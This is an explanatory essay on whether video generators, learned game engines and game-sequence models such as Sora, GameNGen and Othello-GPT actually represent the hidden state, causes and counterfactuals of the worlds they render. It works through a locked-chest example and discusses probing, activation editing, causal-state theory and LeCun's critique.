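# Whether generative world simulators know the worlds they render

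## What these systems generate and what can be asked of them

A generative world simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of a real or invented world to produce more of it. A *video generator*, such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo, produces several seconds of film from a sentence or a picture. A *learned game engine* produces a video game frame by frame in response to the player's key presses, without hand-written game code. A *game-sequence model*, trained only on written lists of moves from a game such as Othello or chess, adds moves to a given list. All of these are *generators*, meaning trained models that produce the next frames or moves of a world from what came before. They output a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of frames or moves.

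People who build generators often say that their systems contain world models. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the term to an early design for a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The term now covers almost any learned representation of how an environment changes, and OpenAI used the stronger phrase "world simulators" in the title of its 2024 report on Sora. These labels are weak evidence of what a generator knows. A film of a ball rolling off a table can look right whether or not anything in the network represents a fact about the ball. The question is whether producing plausible trajectories implies an ability to answer questions about the state of a world, what causes what in it, and what would have happened otherwise.

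### A chest, a key and three questions

The *state* of a world is the set of facts at one moment that, together with the rules and later actions, determine what can happen next. A camera or screen usually shows only part of it. For DOOM, a 1993 shooting game, *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the contents of the program's memory, the observation as the picture on the screen, and the rendering code as the mapping from state to observation. The mapping loses information, so two different states can produce the same picture. *Hidden state* is the part of the state that the current frame or move does not show.

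In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a hidden-state benchmark called WorldState-Bench, use a locked chest to illustrate the problem. The chest should open only for a player who holds a key. Their drawing compares two cases that have the same first frame and the same action and differ only in a hidden variable, `has_key`. In the failure they depict, an ordinary video model opens the chest both times.

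In a slightly changed version of their example, the hidden fact is something that happened earlier. A player picks up a key in one room, walks down a corridor and stops in front of a chest with a button on it. The key is no longer on the screen. Pressing the button opens the chest if the player has the key and does nothing otherwise.

We can then ask about state, such as whether the player holds the key, or about cause, such as whether pressing the button opens the chest. Once a player with the key has pressed the button and the chest has opened, we can also ask whether it would have opened without the key. This is a *counterfactual* question, one about how a particular past episode would have gone if something in it had been different.

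Recordings can be misleading about causes. In an invented example, a hundred recorded players reach the chest, 40 with the key and 60 without. The players know the rule, so 38 of those with the key press the button, but only 2 of those without it do. The chest opens after 38 of these 40 presses, or 95 per cent of the time. If all hundred players were made to press the button, the chest would open for only 40 of them. The 95 per cent figure describes what follows an *observed* press, while 40 per cent describes what follows an *intervention*, in which someone sets the action from outside, regardless of the player's reasons.

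Answering the counterfactual question requires even more, because it keeps the rest of the episode fixed. If another character unlocked the chest a minute earlier, out of view, the chest would have opened without the key, and statistics about chests in general could not reveal that.

None of this is hard for a hand-written game, because the engine stores `has_key` as a variable and checks it before drawing anything. A programmer can read the variable, run the press, or reload a saved game with the variable changed. A generator has no such labeled variable, and whether it has an equivalent depends partly on how it produces its output.

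### Video out of noise

Raw video takes up a lot of data, so a video generator works on a compressed version. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes the usual design as having two parts. A compressor, trained only to reconstruct frames accurately, turns them into a smaller array of numbers, called the *latent* video, and turns latents back into frames. A second network then learns to produce latents from noise.

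*Wan* (2025), the technical report on an open video generator from Alibaba, describes a compressor that shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, which *RGBX-Next* (2026) calls typical of recent models. The compressor keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position, so a five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels shrinks from about 224 million numbers to about 4.8 million.

To make one training example, take the latent $x_1$ of a real clip, an array $x_0$ of random noise of the same size and a mixing level $t$ between 0 and 1, and blend them:

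$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

The network receives the blend, the level $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the clip's caption. Its target is the direction that leads from the noise to the clip, $x_1 - x_0$, known as the velocity. Training minimises the squared error between the network's output $u$ and that target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x_t, c, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$$

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes Sora's training a little differently, as predicting clean patches of latent video from noisy ones. Under this blend, either target can be computed from the other given $x_t$ and $t$, because $x_1 = x_t + (1-t)(x_1 - x_0)$.

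When a user asks for a video there is no real clip to start from. The generator begins with pure noise and the caption, computes a velocity and moves the whole array a short way along it:

$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta\, u(x_t, c, t)$$

*Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026) gives the same update for recent video generators in general. Wan applies it around 50 times, and then the compressor's decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

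The squared error gives no special weight to a key, so a lid that is wrongly open adds about as much error as any other region that differs from the real clip by the same amount. Training still teaches the model to render the lid correctly when the caption or the rest of the clip makes the outcome predictable. Otherwise, it teaches the model only to produce open and shut lids in the right proportion for clips of that kind.

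The generator also produces all 81 frames together. In the common design, every part of the clip can draw on every other part, including later ones, so the generator does not work forward from the key to the lid. A caption that reads "the player opens the chest" can determine the ending by itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this worry in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, where they note that an apple may fall because the network has captured the dynamics of the scene, or simply because the prompt mentioned a fall.

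A record of the key exists if the player picks it up within the same five-second clip, because those frames are part of the array the system is generating. If the player picked it up in an earlier clip and the user continues from that clip's last frame, the record is lost unless someone writes it into the caption.

### A frame for every key press

A learned game engine cannot make the whole clip at once, because the player has not yet decided what to do. Valevski and colleagues built one, GameNGen, by adapting Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image generator. They first had an automatic player learn DOOM by trial and error and recorded its games, from its first random key presses onwards. They drew 70 million training examples from the recordings.

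In each training example, the network receives a noised latent of the next frame, the latents of the 64 frames before it, and the key presses that went with them, which take the place of the caption. It learns to remove the noise, again under a squared error on the velocity. During play, it generates and shows 20 frames a second, denoising each in four steps. Each new frame then joins the list of past frames, and the oldest drops off.

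During training the past frames come from the real game, but during play they come from the generator's own output, so small errors accumulate. Without a remedy, the picture degrades after 20 to 30 frames even when the player stands still. Valevski and colleagues added random noise to the past frames during training, which taught the network to correct errors in them. Ten raters then compared 130 short clips with the real game and picked out the real one 58 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The researchers, who knew the weak spots, could often tell the two apart within seconds.

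The 64 frames are GameNGen's *context window*, the stretch of the past that a generator can still use, and they cover a little over three seconds. If a player takes ten seconds to walk from the key to the chest, the pick-up is outside the window by the time the player arrives. Some facts remain available for longer because they stay on the screen. DOOM displays health, ammunition and available weapons, so each new frame includes them. If the game also displayed a key icon, GameNGen could keep track of the key in the same way, and the key would no longer be hidden state.

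For facts with no such display, Valevski and colleagues think that the network relies on heuristics, such as inferring from the ammunition count whether the enemies in an area are already dead. They also give an example of a wrong heuristic. If a player shoots repeatedly, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because the automatic player usually shot when enemies were present. Shooting, which was only evidence of an enemy in the recordings, has become a cause of one in play. The same error could occur with the chest. Recorded players who press the button mostly hold the key, so a generator that no longer has a record of the pick-up can match its training data very well by opening the chest for anyone who presses the button.

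Some designers store the record separately. Wang and colleagues divide these additions into two types. Memory mechanisms keep past frames and select, compress or retrieve them when the generator needs them. Explicit states condense the history into a compact variable that the system keeps updating. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also includes the option of writing the state in words or symbols, as a conventional game does. How well a memory works still depends on what it holds and how the system searches it. Several of the retrieval methods covered in *From Pixels to States* find old frames by camera position. At the chest, such a search could return earlier views of the chest and miss the room where the key had been.

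### The next move

Game-sequence models allow the cleanest experiments because the world is small and its rules are exact. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, Othello-GPT, a model trained on transcripts of Othello games. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and trapped discs flip to the other colour. Four discs start in the centre, leaving 60 squares to play on, so the model's vocabulary has 60 words, one per square, and each game is a sequence of these words. The model starts with random parameters and no information about the rules or even about which squares are neighbours.

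To predict the next move, the network turns each move so far into a list of 512 numbers and passes these lists through eight layers. In each layer, the list for a move can take in information from earlier moves but not from later ones. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. It uses the last list to calculate a probability for each of the 60 squares, and training raises the probability of the move that came next. The larger of the two training sets contains 20 million games in which the players chose legal moves at random. Which legal move comes next in these games is unpredictable, so the best possible forecast spreads its probability over the legal moves and gives none to the rest.

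This changes what training rewards. Which moves are legal depends on the colour of every disc on the board, so the loss depends directly on the state, whereas a video generator's loss depends on the key only through a few image patches showing the chest's lid. Memory also works differently, because the whole game fits in the context window. But the transcript doesn't state the colour of a disc that later moves have flipped, so the network must compute that colour to use it. In the chest game, GameNGen's difficulty would be that the evidence of the key being taken had left its context. A game-sequence model trained on transcripts of the chest game would still have the words "take key" in its window, and the open question would be how it uses them.

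*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extends this kind of experiment to chess, a harder game. Karvonen trained a model to predict the text of real games one character at a time.

### Four meanings of "knows"

The claim that a generator "knows" the player has the key can mean at least four things, and arguments about world models often shift from one meaning to another.

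Saying that a simulator knows a fact may mean that its output shows the fact. For example, a locked chest opens for the player with the key and stays shut for the player without it. A generator that opens every chest produces the correct ending for every player with the key, so Zhang and colleagues give credit for a pair of clips only if both endings are correct.

To say that a simulator knows the player holds the key may mean that the fact is *decodable*, so that someone could tell from the activations just before the button press whether the player holds it. Or it may mean that the fact is *used*, so that changing it inside the network, while leaving the frames alone, changes what the chest's lid does. A fact can be decodable but unused. For example, the frame in which the player takes the key may leave a trace in the activations, as the colour of the wallpaper does, without that trace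 affecting the chest.

In the remaining sense of "know", a system knows a fact if it can answer a question about it. Most video generators can answer only with more video, so the question has to be a scene whose continuation depends on the fact. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) does something similar with move lists. In a suitable notation, a move is written as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches. If a prompt stops after the starting square, the model has to complete the move, and its completion gives evidence about which piece, if any, the model has placed there. This test does not require access to the model's activations.

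Answering can vary independently of the other three. A language model attached to the generator might correctly report that the player holds the key while the generated lid stays shut. A generator might also open exactly the right chests even though no prompt can get it to state whether the player holds the key.

### Reading and editing activations

The tool for testing whether a fact is decodable is a *probe*, a small classifier or regressor trained on a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. To build one for the key, an experimenter would run many episodes, half with the key and half without, and save the activations $x$ from the moment before each press. The simplest version, a *linear* probe, learns one weight for each activation and a constant, adds up the weighted activations and converts the sum into a probability:

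$$p(\text{key held}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The experimenter then tests the probe on fresh episodes. In Othello each square can be black, white or empty, so a linear probe has three sets of 512 weights per square and picks the condition with the highest score.

Linear probes are popular because they can compute very little. The activations are computed from the input, so a large enough probe might work out the board from them by itself, and its success would not show that the model had done so. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so its success makes it more likely that the fact was already there in a simple form. Its failure is limited evidence that the fact is absent, because the model may store the fact under a different description from the one the experimenter chose.

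Even a weak probe's accuracy is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds what the same kind of probe achieves on an untrained network. In the Othello experiments, always guessing "empty" is wrong for about 47 per cent of squares, but when Li and colleagues trained linear probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the error was only 27 to 29 per cent. The untrained network has learned nothing about Othello, but its activations still depend on the moves it is given, so a probe can recover some of the board from them.

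Even a large margin doesn't prove that the model uses the fact being probed for. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) describe probing as "correlational, not causal". A probe can detect something that correlates with the fact instead of the fact itself. If every player with a key happened to enter by the left-hand door, a probe for the key could score perfectly by detecting the door. And when the activations do encode the fact, later layers may ignore it.

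The remedy is to change the activations and watch the output. Li and colleagues took a position in an Othello game and picked one disc to flip. They then adjusted the activations, in small steps, until their probe reported the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of a step. They had to repeat the edit in each layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers also draw on activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. Nanda and colleagues found that they could also make the edit simply by adding a vector to the activations at every layer. The vector points in the direction defined by a linear probe's weights for one state of a square.

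Scoring an edit requires a prediction that could fail. If the network uses the board, its most probable moves after the edit should be the ones legal on the altered board, including moves that are illegal in the game actually played. Nanda and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions, counting both wrong and missing moves as errors. Measured against the altered board, the network averaged 2.7 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with the added direction.

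Such a result shows that the output depends on that direction in the positions tested. The network might still get some moves right by a second route that doesn't use its representation of the board. In the corresponding experiment for the chest, researchers would take an episode without the key, push the activations in the "key held" direction as the player presses the button, and check whether the lid opens while the rest of the picture stays the same. This would be more laborious on a video generator than on Othello-GPT, because the network computes its activations again at each of some 50 denoising steps, and the next step might undo an edit.

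## The view that generating a world well requires knowing it

Bill Peebles, then head of OpenAI's Sora team, gave the reasoning behind this view in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He argued that, with enough data and computing power, a language model has to develop an internal representation of how the world works to predict the next word, and that the same holds for video. One network has to continue cartoons, basketball games and conversations, so training favours concepts that help with all of them. On this account, a generator trained on enough recordings of the chest, some where the lid opens and some where it stays shut, will learn about the key because the key distinguishes the two cases.

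### What the builders have claimed

In its Sora report of February 2024, OpenAI listed several abilities that its engineers had not built in. As the camera moves, people and scenery move consistently through three-dimensional space. People, animals and objects often, "though not always", continue to exist when they are hidden or leave the frame. A painter's strokes stay on the canvas. When a caption mentioned Minecraft, Sora rendered the game's world and controlled the player in it. OpenAI attributed these abilities purely to scale, and called further scaling a promising path towards general simulators of the physical and digital world.

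The evidence consisted of example clips, with no count of how often each ability failed. The Minecraft clips are also an easier test than they look, because Sora generated the player's actions as well as the pictures and never had to respond to someone else's button presses.

In the same report, OpenAI admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong, that food did not always change when someone ate it, that long clips lost coherence and that objects appeared from nowhere. OpenAI's launch page, *Sora*, added that the model "may not understand specific instances of cause and effect", and gave the example of a cookie that has no bite mark after a person bites it. This example is similar to the chest, since in both cases an earlier event should change how an object looks later. OpenAI expected more scale to fix such failures.

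Its next model seemed to support this. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), earlier video generators were "overoptimistic" and might make the ball jump to the hoop after a basketball player missed a shot, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. OpenAI wrote that many of the remaining mistakes looked like mistakes by the simulated player, and that a useful world simulator must be able to model failure. This bears on the worry that a caption alone can determine how a clip ends, because if a caption asks for a basket and the ball bounces out, something else has determined where the ball goes. But OpenAI didn't publish how often this happens either, and it called the model "far from perfect". Peebles thought scientists might one day run experiments inside such a model, though probably only after another large jump in quality.

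Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) of Google DeepMind, in *Genie 3*, described world models as systems that "use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it", and credited the video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 with a deep understanding of intuitive physics. Other researchers at the company have since presented Veo 3 as a general visual reasoner. Genie 3 is a learned game engine that builds a world from a written description and lets a user move through it at 24 frames a second. Its visual memory lasts about a minute, compared with three seconds for GameNGen, and the trees beside a building look the same when the user turns away and back. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that this consistency emerged without any explicit three-dimensional model of the scene. They also list limits, including a narrow range of actions and sessions of only a few minutes.

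Users of Genie 3 can type in events, such as a change of weather or a new character. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes this as a way to "model counterfactuals". A typed storm is an intervention rather than a counterfactual, because it changes the world from then on instead of replaying a past episode.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The app closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the service used by other companies' software would close on 24 September. A spokesperson said the research team would continue to work on world simulation, now for robotics (Engadget, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Google meanwhile opened a Genie 3 prototype to some paying subscribers in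 the United States. Its announcement, *Project Genie*, defines a world model as something that simulates how an environment changes and how actions affect it, without mentioning "understanding". None of these business decisions is evidence about what the networks represent.

### Pasts that lead to different futures

A more exact argument for the view does not depend on anyone's choice of clips. It is easiest to follow if we reduce the chest game to written transcripts. Each transcript starts with TAKE if the player picks up the key and LEAVE if not. Any number of WALKs follow, then one PRESS. The last word is OPEN if the transcript started with TAKE and SHUT if it started with LEAVE.

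In the 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out how much a machine must remember to recognise sequences that follow a set of rules. Let $L$ be the set of complete legal games. Two beginnings $x$ and $y$ are equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn them into legal games:

$$x \sim y \iff \text{for every } z:\ (xz \in L \iff yz \in L)$$

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite-state machine can recognise $L$ only if the beginnings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has exactly one state for each class.

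The beginnings TAKE WALK WALK and LEAVE WALK WALK belong to different classes, even though their last two words are the same, because adding PRESS OPEN produces a legal game from the first and an illegal one from the second. TAKE WALK and TAKE WALK WALK WALK belong to the same class because the length of the walk has no effect on what may follow. The chest game has seven classes: the empty beginning, walking with the key, walking without it, having pressed with it, having pressed without it, finished games, and transcripts that have already broken a rule. The difference between the two walking classes is the variable `has_key`, which we have recovered from the list of legal games alone.

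For worlds that involve chance, the matching idea is the *causal state*. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future:

$$\epsilon(\text{past}) = \{\text{past}' : P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}') = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past})\ \text{for every future}\}$$

They describe building this grouping in steps, first grouping pasts by their probabilities for the next observation, then splitting the groups by the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. If players in the chest game press the button at the same rate whether or not they hold the key, all walking players fall into one group at the first step, because the next word is WALK or PRESS with the same probabilities for each of them. The group splits at the second step, because PRESS OPEN is possible only with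 the key and PRESS SHUT only without it. So even a network that only predicts the next word will eventually need a distinction that doesn't affect its current prediction.

Suppose an exact predictor summarizes the past and forecasts from the summary alone. If two pasts with different futures shared a summary, they would receive the same forecast, which would be wrong for at least one of them. The summary must therefore distinguish every causal state from every other. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved, for endless sequences whose statistics do not change over time, that the causal states are also the smallest summary with the greatest possible predictive power. A later overview, *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, calls any other optimal predictor a disguised version of them.

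The best argument for the view is that a generator that matched its world exactly would have to distinguish players who have the key from players who don't, regardless of how it was built or what its makers intended.

### Belief states in small transformers

Often the observations do not settle the state, and an exact predictor then has to keep track of probabilities. A *belief state* is the probability of each possible hidden state, given everything observed so far. Of the hundred invented players described earlier, 40 held the key, so an observer who missed the pick-up starts with the belief (0.40, 0.60) for "key" and "no key". A player then presses the button. Of the players with the key 95 per cent press, and of those without it one in thirty. Multiplying gives (0.38, 0.02), and dividing by the sum gives the new belief, (0.95, 0.05). In general, when the observer sees a symbol $x$, the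 belief $\eta$ becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the table $T^{(x)}$ lists the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained a small four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible beliefs form a fractal. When Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to these three probabilities, the map's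 outputs formed the same fractal.

They fitted a map on 20 per cent of the inputs, and it worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. The fractal emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the map was not flexible enough to draw a fractal from arbitrary activations.

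Their second process is more like the chest example. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and the observer has to work out where in the cycle the sequence is. An ideal observer moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit, just as players walking with and without the key do. The researchers found these beliefs in the activations of all layers taken together, but not in any single layer. The network had kept distinctions it did not need for predicting the next bit, since distances between the represented beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched distances between next-bit forecasts much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

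Two small projects followed within weeks at a research sprint on the subject. As Shai and colleagues report, Keenan Pepper found the same beliefs in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A network can therefore predict exactly without storing beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. Training did produce that form here, but this is an empirical finding.

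Shai and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why probes find board positions in models trained on Othello and chess moves, since the position determines which moves can follow. In a real board game, however, the beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress them in a way the theory doesn't yet describe. The processes they tested had at most five hidden states and three symbols. They also did not edit the activations, so although the beliefs can be decoded from these networks, nobody has shown that the networks use them.

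### From exact prediction to plausible film

Real generators are not exact, and the argument has no approximate version that would cover them. Consider a learned game engine that has lost track of the key and gives the lid a 95 per cent chance of opening after every press. Compared with an engine that knows who has the key, its average loss per press on the recordings is

$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

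The training penalty for failing to track whether the player has the key is therefore small. A network of limited size may do better to use its capacity for wall textures, which appear in every frame, and a viewer would hardly notice the mistakes about the key. If half the players who pressed had lacked the key, the penalty would be a full bit per press and the training signal would be much stronger. So the argument makes it likely that a generator tracks facts that matter often and visibly, but it gives much less reason to expect this of facts that matter rarely.

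The exact argument also covers more than obeying the world's rules. Call a generator *sound* if it never produces a continuation that those rules forbid. A game-sequence model could be sound without tracking the key if it only generated sequences in which players walk forever and never press the button. A learned game engine can't avoid tracking the key this way, because the player decides when to press the button.

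Even exact prediction yields only the distinctions that affect what the camera or transcript records. If the chest may contain gold but nobody ever looks inside, then pasts with gold and pasts without it have the same observable futures and share a causal state. Prediction can also fail to separate facts that always occur together. If all the players with the key, and no others, came in by the left-hand door, then the door and the key divide the recorded pasts in the same way, and a perfect predictor of the recordings need not have determined which of the two opens the chest. Despite the name "causal state", Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters their theory "only in an extremely weak sense", meaning that one kind of event regularly follows another.

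The argument assumed that the predictor works from a summary of the past, but Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that no summary predicts better than the whole past. A transformer that still has the transcript in its context window can get through the entire walk without working out who has the key, because it can look back for TAKE when PRESS arrives. A recurrent network can't look back, and Shai and colleagues regard the conclusion as proven for recurrent networks. For transformers they call it "much less obvious", and hypothesize that the necessary information is present somewhere across the layers at each position.

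Peebles's own explanation of object permanence fits this picture. He says it arises because every patch of the clip can exchange information with every other patch. A person who walks behind a pillar can reappear in the same coat because the network can still use the frames from before the pillar, so it doesn't need to have stored a fact about the coat anywhere else. GameNGen can no longer use the earlier frames once the pick-up has left its context window, so even a perfect predictor could give only the 95 per cent.

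Causal states also don't come with names. An exact predictor has to treat two walking players differently when they press the button, but it doesn't have to describe the difference in terms of keys or have any output that could answer a question. Finding out from the network whether the player has the key still requires a translation from its groupings into words, which the mathematics doesn't supply.

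### Agents that reach many goals

A separate theorem sometimes appears in support of the view, because its conclusion sounds the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. By a model they mean an estimate of the *transition function*, the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent may have any architecture and any training. What matters is that it can pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals, and that its chance of success at each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can watch its choices can then recover an estimate $\hat P$ with

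$$\lvert \hat P - P \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a worn lock might let a player with the key open the lid on 70 per cent of presses, with the lid falling shut after each opening. We ask the agent to achieve either more than $k$ openings or at most $k$ over its next 40 presses, and arrange that its first action shows which it has picked. A competent agent picks "more than" when $k$ is 20 and "at most" when $k$ is 36. It switches near 28, which is 70 per cent of 40, so its choices reveal the lock's probability. By the formula, the choices of an agent with $n = 100$ and no avoidable failures give this probability to within about 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, its choices still give the probability to within about 0.092.

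Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem in the paper limits the result. An agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities. At the chest, pressing is more likely to open the lid than waiting, whether a press works 60 or 90 per cent of the time, so the right choice gives no information about the probability.

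Plausible output does not meet the theorem's premise, because a video generator does not have the goal of opening the chest, and a film of a player failing to open it can be as convincing as a film of success. A learned game engine is different again. Its output is already a forecast of what an action leads to, so nobody has to extract a transition function from its choices, and the question is whether the forecast is right. The engine that opens the lid after 95 per cent of all presses produces believable footage, but for a player without the key, the true probability is zero, so the engine's error is 0.95.

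The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it does not cover the hidden key. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to lift that restriction. Richens and colleagues show that the model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but they note that the agent might not use it to plan, and they decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. A transition function also does not always determine what causes what, because when two variables change at the same moment, almost any such function fits causation in either direction between them.

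## The view that plausible output needs no such knowledge

No real generator matches its world exactly, and sceptics argue that an approximate match can look right without the generator knowing the facts behind it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at the start-up AMI Labs, made this point soon after OpenAI presented Sora. In a post that the headset maker VIVE quotes on its blog, he wrote that "the space of plausible videos is very large" and that a generator needs to produce only one of them to succeed, which is a different task from predicting what an action will cause.

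A viewer who did not see whether the player took the key will believe a clip in which the chest opens and also one in which it stays shut. A generator that ignores the key and opens the chest at random half the time will therefore always produce a believable clip, but it will get the ending wrong half the time. LeCun's point concerns what realism can prove, so it leaves open whether a particular generator tracks the key.

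### What a rare fact is worth in training

Viewers may not know the right ending, but the training recordings contain it. How strongly training pushes a generator to learn about the key depends on how often the key matters. Suppose players try the chest in one frame in a thousand, half of them hold the key, and the pick-up is still in the context window. As in the earlier calculation for evenly split players, ignoring the key then costs one bit per attempt. Averaged over all frames, the penalty is

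$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 1\ \text{bit} = 0.001\ \text{bits per frame}$$

Textures matter in every frame. Wan's compressor leaves about 60,000 numbers per frame. If a slightly better model of wood grain and plaster saved a millionth of a bit on each number, it would save 0.06 bits per frame, sixty times as much as the key. A network with limited capacity or training time will therefore tend to improve its textures first.

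Video generators train on squared error instead of bits, but the result is similar. Say that the lid covers 1 per cent of the picture, and that open and shut lids differ by $d$ in each latent number there. Starting from pure noise, a network that ignores the key does best by predicting the midpoint, which is wrong by $d/2$ across the lid. Averaged over the whole picture and all frames, this adds

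$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2 = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}\, d^2$$

An error of about $d/630$ in every number of every frame would add the same penalty. The penalty is even smaller at later denoising steps, because the partly denoised clip already shows which way the lid is moving.

So two generators can have almost the same average loss and behave very differently at the chest. Human raters would miss the difference too. A test with 130 clips, as many as GameNGen's raters saw, would contain 7,800 frames if each clip lasted three seconds at 20 frames a second. Those frames would include about eight attempts to open the chest, and the coin-tossing generator would get about four wrong. The raters couldn't tell, because the player took or left the key before the clip began. The paired clips that Zhang, Chan and colleagues use would reveal the problem quickly, because a generator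 that picks endings at random gets both clips right in only a quarter of pairs.

This arithmetic bears more on the order in which a generator learns things than on what it can eventually learn. At this rate, GameNGen's 70 million training examples would include 70,000 attempts, and ignoring the key would add 70,000 bits to the loss over the whole set. Once the textures are about as good as they can get, using the key is one of the few remaining ways to reduce the loss. Designers can also record more players at chests. If attempts made up one frame in ten, the penalty would rise to 0.1 bits per frame.

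One rule may also cover many cases. If a hundred kinds of lock in the recordings work the same way, and players try each as often as the chest, a network that learns the rule once saves 0.1 bits per frame. Peebles argues on these grounds that training favours concepts that help in many places. The argument fails if a generator handles a new lock by copying the nearest case in its training data, as some experiments on video generators suggest.

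A generator can't learn some facts from more training on the same recordings. If the pick-up has left the context window, a generator with no other memory loses the full bit however long it trains. If an event never occurs in the recordings, training doesn't penalize the generator for getting it wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that this may be true of the events that matter most, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults.

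### Predicting a description instead of a picture

In slides from a talk, LeCun (2022) explained that a system trained to make a single prediction will output the average of all the plausible ones, which looks blurred. The midpoint lid in the calculation above is such an average. LeCun thinks the remedy is to stop predicting pixels. Diffusion generators avoid blur in the finished video because they start from random noise, and different noise leads to different endings.

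LeCun has nevertheless kept his conclusion. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he claimed that generative prediction does not work for high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data such as video. As a claim about picture quality, this is now plainly wrong. But Landymore, in *OpenAI's Video-Generating AI Is "Doomed to Failure"* (2024), quotes him as having no objection to generating pixels for making videos. He objects to it as a way to learn how the world works, because the network has to predict every detail, including details nobody could predict. He accepts the generative approach for text, which has a finite number of symbols, so his objection does not apply to Othello-GPT or to the written version of the chest game.

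His alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns the picture before an action, $x$, and the picture after it, $y$, into shorter lists of numbers. A predictor then uses the first list and the action $a$ to predict the second:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(x), a) - \mathrm{Enc}(y) \rVert^2$$

Because the loss compares encodings and not pictures, the encoder can leave out the wood grain. Training could also produce an encoder that leaves out everything, since giving the same output for every picture makes the error zero. Designers prevent this collapse in various ways, such as adding a loss term that rewards more informative encodings. In the Brown lecture, LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that predicts an intervention's outcome in an abstract representation of this kind. He lists video generation systems and world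 simulators among the things a world model should not be.

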